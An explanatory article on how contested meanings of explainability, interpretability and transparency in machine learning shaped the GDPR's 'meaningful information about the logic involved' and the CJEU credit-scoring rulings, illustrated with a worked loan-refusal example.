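# How contested definitions of explainability and transparency shaped early AI regulation

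## What do "explainability" and "transparency" mean?

Explainability and transparency are properties that lawmakers, regulators and engineers seek in computer systems that make or shape decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or which patient needs treatment first. Transparency is the broader term. A system is transparent to an audience when that audience has relevant information about the system, its makers or its use. A system is explainable to the extent that someone can describe how it reached an output in terms a person understands. Both properties became pressing concerns with machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past examples. Those rules can consist of millions of numbers, and the engineers who trained the program may not know why it gave one answer rather than another.

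From 2016 on, lawmakers wrote these words and related ones into binding rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A US statute of the same year exempted some software that advises health professionals from medical device regulation. One condition is that the software must be intended to let them independently review the basis for its advice. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, including transparency duties, and creates a right to an explanation of individual decisions for certain high-risk systems.

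Engineering had no settled definition of "explainability" or "transparency" for these laws to adopt. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that papers repeatedly called models "interpretable" without defining the word. He concluded from the literature that researchers had no shared definition, even an unstated one.

### One refused loan

Suppose a lender scores every applicant with one formula and accepts anyone who reaches 600:

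score = 600 + 2 × income in thousands − 40 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 30 and two missed payments scores 600 + 60 − 80 = 580. The lender refuses her, and she asks for an explanation. The answer she gets depends on which meaning of "explanation" the lender, or the law behind her request, uses.

A rejected loan applicant might be told that a program scores all applications using income and payment history, that the lender built it in-house, and that an employee can review the result on request. This disclosure makes the lender more transparent, but every applicant gets the same description, so she can't learn from it that, for example, her score was 20 points too low.

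She might get the formula. Then she can recompute her score, catch an error in her record (one of those missed payments may belong to somebody else) and work out what any other applicant would score. From here on, an "interpretable" model is one simple enough for a person to follow its working directly. Real lenders have some preference for such models. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for building its scores with a fairly simple statistical technique. Lenders also have a reason to keep the details secret, because people who know what counts can raise their scores without becoming any more likely to repay. For example, they can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and leaving it unused.

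She might get the main reasons for the refusal. These depend on whom she is compared with, since a reason for a low score is always a reason for scoring lower than somebody else. A baseline applicant with an income of 40 and no missed payments scores 680, which is 100 points more than the refused applicant. Each input's share of the gap is the points for that input multiplied by her difference from the baseline. Income accounts for 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 and missed payments for −40 × (2 − 0) = −80, so her payment record is the main reason. If the baseline applicant instead has an income of 80 and one missed payment, and so scores 720, the gap is 140 points. Income accounts for 100 of them and missed payments for 40, so the main reason for the same refusal under the same formula is now her low income. Both answers are correct, but a lender that gives reasons without stating the baseline omits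 information that can reverse their order.

Or she might get a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result. With one fewer missed payment, she would have scored 620 and got the loan. With an income of 40, she would have scored exactly 600 and also got it. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the state of explainability research, describes counterfactuals as one of the few kinds of explanation with a well-specified goal, which is to find the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. But someone still has to decide whether one missed payment is a smaller change than ten thousand in income. A counterfactual can also be accurate but useless if it requires something the person can't change, such as her age, and she can do little more about a payment she missed last year.

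If the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that takes in several hundred inputs, handing over the model no longer helps anyone, because nobody can follow the arithmetic. The lender now needs a separate method to produce reasons after the fact, which are called a post-hoc explanation. One common method, which Lipton describes, is to fit a simple linear formula to the network's behaviour near a single case. For the refused applicant, the lender feeds the network many slightly altered versions of her application, records the scores, and finds the simple formula that best reproduces them. The reasons she receives come from this substitute formula. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) calls the match between explanation and model "fidelity" and measures it as the share of cases in which both predict the same result. The paper adds that a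 post-hoc explanation never matches perfectly, so the account she gets may differ from how the network works.

None of these answers shows whether the lender was right to refuse her. To judge that, she would need to know why a missed payment takes off 40 points and not 15, and whether it is fair, or lawful, to count income at all. Those questions call for a justification. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues distinguish this from an explanation: an explanation is descriptive and stays within the decision-making system, while a justification measures the decision against an outside standard, such as the law. A lender could publish its formula in full and still be discriminating. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) says that people usually bridge the gap by intuition, judging a rule by whether it strikes them as sensible or absurd. This works tolerably for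 missed payments but badly for machine learning, which is often valued for finding statistical patterns no one would have guessed. Selbst and Barocas argue that understanding why the rules are what they are requires looking at how people developed the model as well as at the model itself. In the loan case, that would mean finding out which past borrowers the lender learned from, what it was trying to predict, and who chose 600.

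### One decision or all of them, and for whom

The refused applicant wants to know about one decision, while somebody else may want to know how the lender treats people in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call these local and global interpretability, and their example of the local kind is a rejected loan. They expect global interpretability to matter when the aim is scientific understanding or detecting bias, and local interpretability to matter when someone needs a justification for a specific decision.

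With a formula this small, one document can explain both individual decisions and the whole system. Rearranging the formula shows that the lender accepts any applicant whose income is at least 20 thousand for each missed payment. The lender therefore never refuses anyone with a clean record, however poor, a fact that would not appear in any individual refusal letter. The neural network needs separate local and global explanations. Post-hoc methods tend to do better at local ones, on the assumption that even a very complicated model behaves simply for cases close to the one being explained. A global explanation describes the model's average behaviour, which may be a poor guide to how it treats a particular applicant.

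EU law covers explanations of both individual decisions and the process behind them. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues read Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act as giving people a right to an explanation of an individual decision after it is made. They read Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which concern the logic involved and the likely consequences, as covering the process as well as individual decisions, and as applying both before and after a decision. Whether Article 22 gives a right to an explanation has long been disputed.

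The audience for an explanation matters at least as much as its level. Selbst (2017), in *Regulating Inscrutable Systems*, a set of slides for a talk, asks why a glass shattered. One could answer that someone dropped it, that glass is brittle, that the floor was harder than the glass, or that the chemical bonds gave way. Each answer is correct, but the chemistry is a poor reply to someone annoyed about the broken glass. People normally infer from context which answer the questioner wants, but a statute that requires "an explanation" supplies much less context than an everyday conversation.

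The refused applicant needs an explanation that lets her contest the decision or do better next time. The loan officer who can override the score needs to know quickly whether this case is one the model handles badly. Doshi-Velez and Kim also note that the time available varies, since a doctor deciding at the bedside has little time to read, while someone looking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours. A regulator looking for discrimination needs the data, the error rates and the pattern of refusals across groups more than a single counterfactual. The engineer who has to debug the model needs yet another explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines a black box by who cannot understand it. A model can be opaque to its developers, to experts in the field of application or to laypeople, and the remedy for one group may do nothing for another.

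Some evidence suggests that the people who build explanation methods seldom have the law's audiences in mind. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, more than half named trust, debugging or finding patterns in data among their goals. Only three (8.8%) mentioned compliance with regulation. The sample is small and may favour enthusiasts, but the gap is wide. Giving someone an explanation also does not guarantee that they understand it. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) distinguishes the analyst, who interprets evidence about a system, from the recipient, who has to interpret the analyst's account, and treats the recipient's understanding as something to test.

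### What researchers meant by the words

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), asked instead why algorithms are opaque, and found three causes. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies and governments. The second is that most people cannot read code or the mathematics behind it. The third is that machine learning at scale does not fit human reasoning, so even an expert with full access may fail to follow it. The loan formula is opaque for the first reason if the lender hides it and for the second if the applicant cannot do algebra, but never for the third. Her scheme is useful for reading laws because each cause needs a different remedy. For example, a duty to disclose removes secrecy but does not make machine learning at scale easier to follow.

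Lipton found two competing ideas of interpretability in the technical literature, which he called transparency and post-hoc interpretability, and he divided transparency into three kinds. A model has simulatability if a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure and requires that one can prove, for example, that training will settle on a unique solution.

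Lipton used this scheme to dispute a common belief that linear formulas are interpretable and neural networks are not. The lender's formula is transparent with two inputs, but nobody could simulate it with a thousand, although it would still be linear. If engineers have heavily processed the inputs, the formula's parts also lose their plain meaning. A compact neural network could then be easier to follow. Even the numbers in a small formula can mislead. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower flu risk, depending on whether the model includes age and immune deficiency. Lipton added that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. People explain their decisions after the fact, and those explanations can hide the real grounds, as when an admissions office cites "leadership" while discriminating by race or sex.

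Lipton's use of "transparency" conflicts with the lawyers' use, which refers to disclosure. A lender that publishes a long, honest notice about its neural network is transparent in the lawyers' sense, but the network has no transparency in Lipton's sense. A secret two-line formula is transparent in Lipton's sense but not in the lawyers'.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote a year later that there was still "little consensus" on what interpretability is or how to measure it, and that much research relied on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", which makes it the same thing as explainability. They put more emphasis on testing interpretability than on defining it. For the lender, the most demanding of their tests would give explanations to real loan officers and measure whether they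 catch more mistakes. A less demanding test would ask laypeople to predict the score from an explanation, or to name the change that would get the applicant accepted. The least demanding involves no people. It measures a proxy for understanding, such as the number of inputs in the formula, and is only as good as the earlier evidence that the proxy tracks understanding.

They also argued that many systems need no explanation. People don't demand one from a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because its mistakes do little harm or because people have come to trust it through long experience. Explanations are needed when people cannot write down everything they want from a system. A lender can specify accuracy exactly, but it may also want fairness and be unable to reduce that to a number. An explanation then gives people a chance to notice what the specification missed.

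Usage has still not converged. Zhong (2026) finds three camps. Some writers hold that any interpretable model is explainable, some hold that any explainable model is interpretable, and some treat the words as synonyms. *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability*, a systematic review of published definitions, concludes that the literature does not cleanly separate the two concepts. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists between December 2023 and September 2024 for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, and seven were content to use the words interchangeably. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs and ten connected interpretability with its inner workings, which suggests a loose tendency. The academics' answers varied more than those of the people in industry.

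Specialists who distinguish interpretability from explainability do so in different ways. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "interpretable" for models that are simple by design and use "explainability" for post-hoc methods. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, would say that a post-hoc analysis makes a network more interpretable when it reveals what the network responds to, and that explainability begins only when someone connects the finding to what physicists already know. The same analysis can therefore count as explainability under the first definition and interpretability under the second. The philosopher John Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies "interpretable" to explanations, not systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*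 (2026) credits its distinction between interpretability and explainability to Lipton, but Lipton contrasted transparency with post-hoc interpretation and used "interpretability" to cover both.

"Interpretability" has also acquired another meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. It surveys mechanistic interpretability, a branch in which researchers intervene on the internal parts of large neural networks to find out what causes what. Many researchers used the word for models simple enough to need no investigation, but it now also refers to the investigation of complex models. Barez and colleagues concede that practitioners of mechanistic interpretability do not use their own terms consistently either.

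The distinction between a model that people can follow and an opaque one with an explanation attached has held up better than the vocabulary for it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), written by specialists in simple models, complained that papers with "explainability" in the title were sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which presupposes that the two differ. Babic and Cohen pressed the same distinction on legislators in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (2023). Moshkovitz and colleagues also build on it, yet one of them, Srinivas, uses the two terms interchangeably "to align with popular usage" in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about their paper.

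Formal definitions remain rare. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer set questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Based on its answers, only 11% of the papers formally defined their goal, and only 11% included a user study. In a spot check of 25 answers, people agreed with the model 88% of the time. A legislator who took the word "explainable" from this literature in 2016 would have found no settled definition, and the question is still mostly open in 2026.

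### Ambiguity, vagueness and recitals

Legal disputes over such words arise either because a term is ambiguous, with several distinct meanings, or because it is vague, with one meaning whose limits are unclear. The two are easy to confuse. If a statute requires a lender to "explain its scoring", the phrase is ambiguous because it could mean describing the system or giving the reasons for one score, and neither is a weaker version of the other. If the statute requires "the main reasons for the refusal", the phrase is vague because the kind of information required is clear, but how many reasons count as main is not.

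Lipton's paper contains examples of both ambiguity and vagueness. He complains that "interpretability" is ambiguous, and it is, but his own test of simulatability, that a person can work through a model in "reasonable" time, is vague. He grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is limited enough to keep the uncertainty within several orders of magnitude. The difference between ambiguity and vagueness matters when applying the law. To resolve an ambiguity, a court or regulator must choose between meanings, and parties who prepared for the other one may have to start again. If a term is vague, they can work case by case, accumulating examples on either side of a line. The phrase "meaningful information" is both ambiguous and vague, because it leaves open what kind of information a person should get and how much is enough.

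In EU legislation, the legal effect of a word also depends on where it appears. A regulation opens with numbered paragraphs called recitals, in which the legislators explain their reasons and how they understand the text. The numbered articles that follow create the rights and duties. A recital guides the interpretation of an article but creates no duty by itself. For example, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues discuss a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. Its Article 5 requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters that determine how they rank offers, and why some weigh more than others. Recital 25 adds that the description should give readers an adequate understanding of how the ranking works. A platform that publishes no parameters breaches Article 5, while one that publishes an incomprehensible list is at legal risk only because a court may read Article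 5 in light of the recital.

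## Did the GDPR create a right to an explanation?

European law gave people a right to learn about automated decisions two decades before the GDPR. Article 12 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive entitled people to "knowledge of the logic involved" in the automatic processing of their data. Article 15 restricted decisions based solely on such processing and named only one safeguard, a chance for the person to give their point of view. Each member state wrote its own law to implement the directive, so what people could learn about the "logic" depended on where they lived.

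Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, compared several national versions. In France and Britain, a company had to disclose which factors it considered, but not how much weight it gave each one. The refused loan applicant would have learned that missed payments counted, but not that each one lowered her score by 40 points. In Germany, one section of the data protection act let people ask for the main reasons for an automated decision that went against them and, separately, about the "logical structure" of the processing. Austria's data protection commission suggested in 2007 that a company might have to disclose both its criteria and their weights, but left the limits set by trade secrets to be decided case by case.

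Few of these rules reached a court. In January 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that people could find out which data SCHUFA, a credit agency, had used to score them, but not the formula, the weights or the groups it compared them with. The court did not rule on how much of the "logic" SCHUFA had to disclose, because it found that a human had made the decision and the software had only prepared the evidence. After almost twenty years, "logic involved" still had no settled meaning, and the GDPR used the phrase again.

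### How the explanation ended up in a recital

The European Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. In November 2013, the European Parliament's civil liberties committee proposed one. Its amendment to what is now Article 22 would have given a person facing a serious automated decision a binding right to a human assessment and to "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Parliament adopted its position on the law in March 2014.

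The Council, which represents the member states' governments, instead put the explanation in a recital in its draft of December 2014. It kept three safeguards in the article: human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to contest the decision. The final text of 2016 does the same. Article 22(3) and Recital 71 list nearly identical safeguards, but only the recital includes an explanation.

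The move also made the words ambiguous. In the committee's version, "such assessment" plainly meant the human assessment mentioned just before it. Recital 71 refers to "human intervention" instead, so "such assessment" could mean either the human's review or the software's evaluation. If it means the human's review, the loan applicant gets an explanation only after an employee reviews her case, and the employee could give his own reasons without mentioning the score. If it means the software's evaluation, she can ask why the software rejected her application.

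### What the articles require

Three articles of the GDPR require organisations to give people information about automated decisions, and they do so in the same words.

| Provision | When it applies | What the person is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | When an organisation collects data from the person | Notice of automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and envisaged consequences for the person |
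| Article 14(2)(g) | Within a month, when the data come from someone else | The same |
| Article 15(1)(h) | Whenever the person asks | The same |
| Article 22(3) | When an automated decision rests on a contract or on explicit consent | At least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | As a guide to reading Article 22 | The safeguards in Article 22(3), plus "specific information" and an explanation of the decision |

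Any right to an explanation depends on Article 22(1), which covers only decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and contains safeguards. The duty to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" applies "at least" to these decisions, which leaves open whether it extends further. The GDPR defines neither "meaningful" nor "logic".

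### The announcement and the denial

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman told machine-learning researchers in the summer of 2016 that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. They warned that the law could force a complete overhaul of widely used techniques, and asked what hope there was of explaining the weights in a multilayer neural network.

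Goodman and Flaxman's legal argument was short, and it changed between versions of their paper. The first version relied on Recital 71, according to Selbst and Powles (2017) in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. The passage they quote from that version has "algorithmic assessment" where the recital has "such assessment", which settles the ambiguity without arguing for either reading. By August 2016, Goodman and Flaxman had stopped using the recital's mention of an explanation and relied on Articles 13 and 14. In their 2017 journal version, they wrote that the law "may" create the right, where they had earlier written "will".

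They were also unclear about what people would receive. In the abstract, they promise an explanation of a decision about the user. In the body of the paper, they say an adequate explanation must at least show how inputs relate to predictions, so that people can ask which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority. Both questions are about how the lender treats applicants in general, so a refused applicant could know the answers without knowing why she was refused.

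Wachter and colleagues replied that the right did not exist. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general, which they called "system functionality", from explanations of a specific decision. They also distinguished explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Before scoring anyone, a credit agency can describe the types of data it uses and what the score is for. It can tell a person which of her data counted, and how much, only after scoring her. Wachter and colleagues accepted that the GDPR gives people a right to a general account of the system, which they called a "right to be informed", but denied that it gives them a right to have a specific decision explained after it is made.

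Selbst and Powles thought that both papers had neglected the most important phrase, "meaningful information about the logic involved". They argued that this phrase creates a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. In their view, information is meaningful if an ordinary person can understand it and use it, for example to contest the decision or work out whether she has a discrimination claim. They preferred this flexible test to a stricter rule, such as one requiring companies to disclose the main factors in each decision, because a stricter rule might keep companies from using neural networks that they could usefully explain in another way.

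### Testing the arguments on the text

The two sides agreed more about Article 22 than their papers' titles suggest. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation, and cited a Court of Justice ruling that a recital "cannot in itself constitute" a legal rule. Selbst and Powles accepted that Article 22 alone does not establish the right, but thought Recital 71 should still influence how courts read the binding articles.

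Wachter and colleagues disagreed with Selbst and Powles about the drafting history. Wachter and colleagues argued that legislators deliberately chose not to create a binding right when they moved the explanation to a recital. Selbst and Powles called the history inconclusive. Negotiators discarded many proposals, and they may have left the explanation out of Article 22 because they thought Articles 12 to 15 already covered it. Wachter and colleagues have the better argument on Article 22, since an explicit right was proposed and the final article omits it. But that omission is weak evidence about Articles 13 to 15, which have their own wording. Article 22(3) also introduces its list of safeguards with "at least", so a court could still treat an explanation as one of the "suitable measures" that the article requires, as Wachter and colleagues conceded.

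They added that it would be unfair to fine a company for breaching a duty that no one had clearly laid down. This is a reasonable objection to deriving a duty from a recital. It is less persuasive against Articles 13 to 15, where the duty to give meaningful information is explicit and only its extent is uncertain.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's main argument about Articles 13 and 14 concerned timing. A lender has to give notice when it collects an applicant's data, and it cannot give reasons for a decision it has not yet made. Selbst and Powles answered that most trained models always give the same output for the same input, so anyone with the model and the applicant's data can work out the result before the lender formally issues a decision. With the two-input loan formula, the applicant could calculate her 580 points herself. But she would need the whole formula, and Selbst and Powles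 admitted that trade secrecy could prevent that. With a neural network, the lender could predict the refusal and still be unable to give a reason for it.

The timing argument is therefore fairly strong for Article 13. It is weaker for Article 14, because a lender that gets its data from a credit agency has up to a month to give notice and may have refused the applicant by then. It fails for Article 15, because the applicant can ask for information at any time.

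For Article 15, Wachter and colleagues relied on the wording instead. The article repeats the language of Articles 13 and 14, so they thought it should mean the same. "Envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and the German version refers to intended effects. If "logic involved" meant the reasons for a past decision, they argued, the rest of the sentence would make no sense once the decision had been made. Selbst and Powles objected that this was circular, because the narrow reading of Articles 13 and 14 came from a time limit that Article 15 does not have. The objection seems right. "Envisaged" also describes only the consequences, not the logic, so a lender could coherently tell a refused applicant both how it arrived at her score and how the score might affect her in future.

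The contrast with Recital 71 gave Wachter and colleagues a stronger argument. The recital uses the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" for explaining a particular decision, but the legislators left that phrase out of Article 15. Selbst and Powles had no direct answer to this, although they raised another possible reading without committing to it. Article 15 requires information about the consequences "for the data subject", the person whose data it is, and those words might mean that the information about the logic must also cover how the system treated that person.

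Both papers used translations of the GDPR as evidence. Selbst and Powles noted that the French and Dutch versions call for "useful" information, while the German adjective, *aussagekräftig*, means roughly "informative". This supports their view that the information must serve some purpose. But a general description can also be useful, so the wording does not show that the purpose requires reasons for an individual decision.

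The two sides also disagreed about how much the old Directive mattered. Wachter and colleagues expected courts to follow national practice under the Directive, which had mostly limited people to general information. They gave particular weight to the German statute because its separate right to reasons would have been unnecessary if "logic" already included them. Selbst and Powles replied that these were non-binding German and Austrian readings of a law that the GDPR had replaced. The new law required "meaningful information" where the old one required "knowledge", and it added rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. The German statute is good evidence of how German legislators understood the Directive, but the GDPR's wording differs too much for that evidence to settle the matter.

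Selbst and Powles had a similar disagreement with Wachter and colleagues over trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues thought that companies' interests could heavily curtail even the right to be informed, as they had in the SCHUFA case. Selbst and Powles noted that this argument depended on Recitals 47 and 63, although Wachter and colleagues had refused to treat Recital 71 as binding.

### What counted as an "explanation"

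Part of the dispute was only about the word "explanation". The title of Wachter and colleagues' paper denies a right to explanation, but the paper describes the right to be informed as a limited right to an explanation of how the system works. Selbst and Powles accused them of defining "explanation" narrowly in order to reject the right, and predicted that the first company to defend a case under these articles would cite the title. Everyone in this exchange agreed that the GDPR requires a general account of a scoring system, whether or not that counts as an explanation.

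The substantive question was whether the refused applicant could insist on information about her own case. Selbst and Powles argued that explaining the system can't be separated from explaining a decision, because a complete explanation of the system covers every decision it makes. One of Wachter and colleagues' own examples of system functionality was a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to a result, and anyone who can read the chart can work out her own result. But neither side thought that the GDPR required a complete explanation, and a partial explanation of the system can leave individual decisions unexplained. For example, a lender that discloses only that its system uses "income and payment history" hasn't explained why it refused any particular applicant.

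Selbst and Powles answered that such a list is hardly meaningful. Similarly, they argued that an account of which inputs matter on average may inform most applicants but be useless to one whom the system treats unusually, and each applicant has her own right to meaningful information. The argument over two kinds of explanation therefore became an argument over how much "meaningful" requires. Selbst and Powles based their answer on the purpose of the GDPR, including its requirement that organisations help people exercise their rights. This is a sensible reading of the law, but the word "meaningful" alone does not require it.

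In a 2017 article, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued for replacing the term "explanation" with "legibility", which combines transparency with comprehensibility, so that disclosing information is not enough if the person cannot understand it. They read Articles 13 to 15 and 22 together and concluded that people should be able to understand both how an algorithm is built and how an organisation uses it. They proposed that organisations test their own systems for legibility. Apart from the terminology, their position was close to that of Selbst and Powles. The new term avoided the dispute over "explanation" but left open how much a person must understand.

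Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would help much even if it existed. In the title of their 2017 article, they called an explanation "probably not the remedy you are looking for". They feared that pursuing explanations would distract from other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments and certification, which put the work on organisations rather than individuals. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they described Article 22 as mainly a right to stop an automated decision unless a human reviews it when it is challenged. They called the combination of article and recital a "strange mishmash" that might mean different things in different countries. Their legal doubts put them nearer to Wachter and colleagues, but their main objection was to the policy, because an applicant who received a perfect explanation of her refusal would still have to notice what was wrong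 with it and find the time to fight it.

### The regulators' guidelines

National data protection authorities had to enforce these articles from May 2018, before any court had interpreted them. Their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party (named after an article of the 1995 Directive), published its interpretation in *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). It adopted the first version in October 2017 and a revised one in February 2018.

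In its guidelines, the Working Party took a broad view of which decisions the law covers. Wachter and colleagues had warned that a company might escape the rules by involving a human in name only. The Working Party said that human involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it. Someone who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result does not count. The Working Party also read Article 22(1) as a general prohibition, so people are protected without having to object.

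The October and February versions differ on "meaningful information". Both required organisations to find simple ways of describing the rationale or criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm, and neither accepted complexity as an excuse for failing to explain. The October version added only that the information should be "meaningful to the data subject", which repeats the statute. The February version required enough information for the person "to understand the reasons for the decision", which goes well beyond a general description and is close to what Selbst and Powles wanted.

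But the Working Party applied this standard to Articles 13 and 14. It agreed with Wachter and colleagues on Article 15, denying in both versions that the article gives a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Under the February version, a person who makes a request should receive general information, including the factors considered and their weight "on an aggregate level". The refused applicant could learn that missed payments usually matter more than income, but not that her own missed payments lowered her score by 80 points.

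Oddly, the Working Party read Articles 13 and 14, which usually apply before a decision, as requiring enough information to understand the reasons for it, but read Article 15, which people can use afterwards, as requiring only general information. It justified its reading of Article 15 by citing the phrase "envisaged consequences", but Articles 13 and 14 contain the same phrase. It also cited Recital 63, which mentions the logic and the consequences of processing but not the reasons for a decision.

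The guidelines' example of a refused loan doesn't resolve this. The lender tells the applicant which main characteristics it considered, where the information came from and why it is relevant. It might list her application form, her past account conduct, including any arrears, and public records of fraud or insolvency. It also assures her that it regularly tests its scoring methods and tells her whom to contact for a reconsideration. She still may not know which of these characteristics led to the refusal. A lender could therefore follow the example closely and fall short of the standard set out above it.

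The Working Party also quoted Recital 71 and observed that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis". That suggests people could obtain an explanation through their binding right to contest decisions under Article 22(3). But the guidelines did not set out a separate duty to explain each decision on request.

The guidelines also did not cover what a lender should do if nobody could explain why its neural network reached a decision, or how closely a post-hoc explanation had to match the model. The October version did address trade secrets, which were to outweigh a person's right of access only in rare circumstances. The guidelines were advisory and did not bind the courts. The EU's Court of Justice did not rule on what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires until 2025.

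## How did courts decide what counts as "meaningful information"?

Courts were slow to interpret the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The duty to provide this information is certain only where Article 22 applies, and companies can sidestep Article 22 when two of them share the work. A credit agency can say that it only supplies a score and the bank decides, while the bank can say that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. SCHUFA had won with roughly this argument in 2014, under the old Directive, and tried it again under the GDPR.

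### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors it had used and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, which rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

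The CJEU (2023) ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, provided that a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the term broadly enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation, partly because Recital 71 mentions a decision that "may include a measure". Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The scores also affected people significantly, as Article 22 requires, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

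The Court's practical argument is more persuasive than its reading of the word "decision". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, because it would have decided nothing. OQ would have had a right to an explanation only from the bank, which generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

The ruling resolved an ambiguity over whether "decision" meant the score or the refusal that followed it. But the new test is vague, because the Court did not specify how strongly a bank must draw on the score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, noted that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks use the scores. A bank that turns away nearly everyone with a low score clearly meets the test, but one that also weighs the applicant's income and history as a customer may not.

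The answer affected SCHUFA's core business as well as OQ's access to information, because the Court confirmed that Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless one of its exceptions applies. SCHUFA now needed an exception, and the Wiesbaden court thought that only one provision of German law could supply it. It doubted that the provision did so, because the provision regulates the use of scores, not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

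### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment arose from a mobile phone operator's refusal to give a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more.

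In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the law. The agency had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but this did not let her understand how it had calculated the score. The decision became final, but the agency disclosed nothing further. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused, saying the agency had already told her enough.

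She then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out what the agency should hand over. The court appointed an expert, who said the agency should at least give CK the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex. It should also give her the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. (A lender might, for example, give the same points to every income between 30 and 39 thousand.) The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after her own, so that she could check all this.

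The expert had reason to worry about whether CK could check what the agency told her. According to the information she had received, including the score, her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her on the basis of the agency's assessment. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency had given her false information, and asked the Court of Justice whether the right to information had any value if she could not verify the answer.

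### How the Court read the words

The judges started with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ across the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to important information. The German and English adjectives can mean that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. Selbst and Powles had picked out the versions that favoured usefulness, but the Court treated all the meanings as complementary. A company therefore has to give information that is relevant, substantive and easy to understand.

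The Court read "logic" in the same inclusive way. The Czech version of the GDPR refers to the procedure and the Polish to the principles, and the Court concluded that the phrase covers all relevant information about both. Article 12 also requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

Turning to the purpose of the right, the Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. It cited Recital 71 and held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced for them. Scholars had argued since 2016 over whether the GDPR gave people this right.

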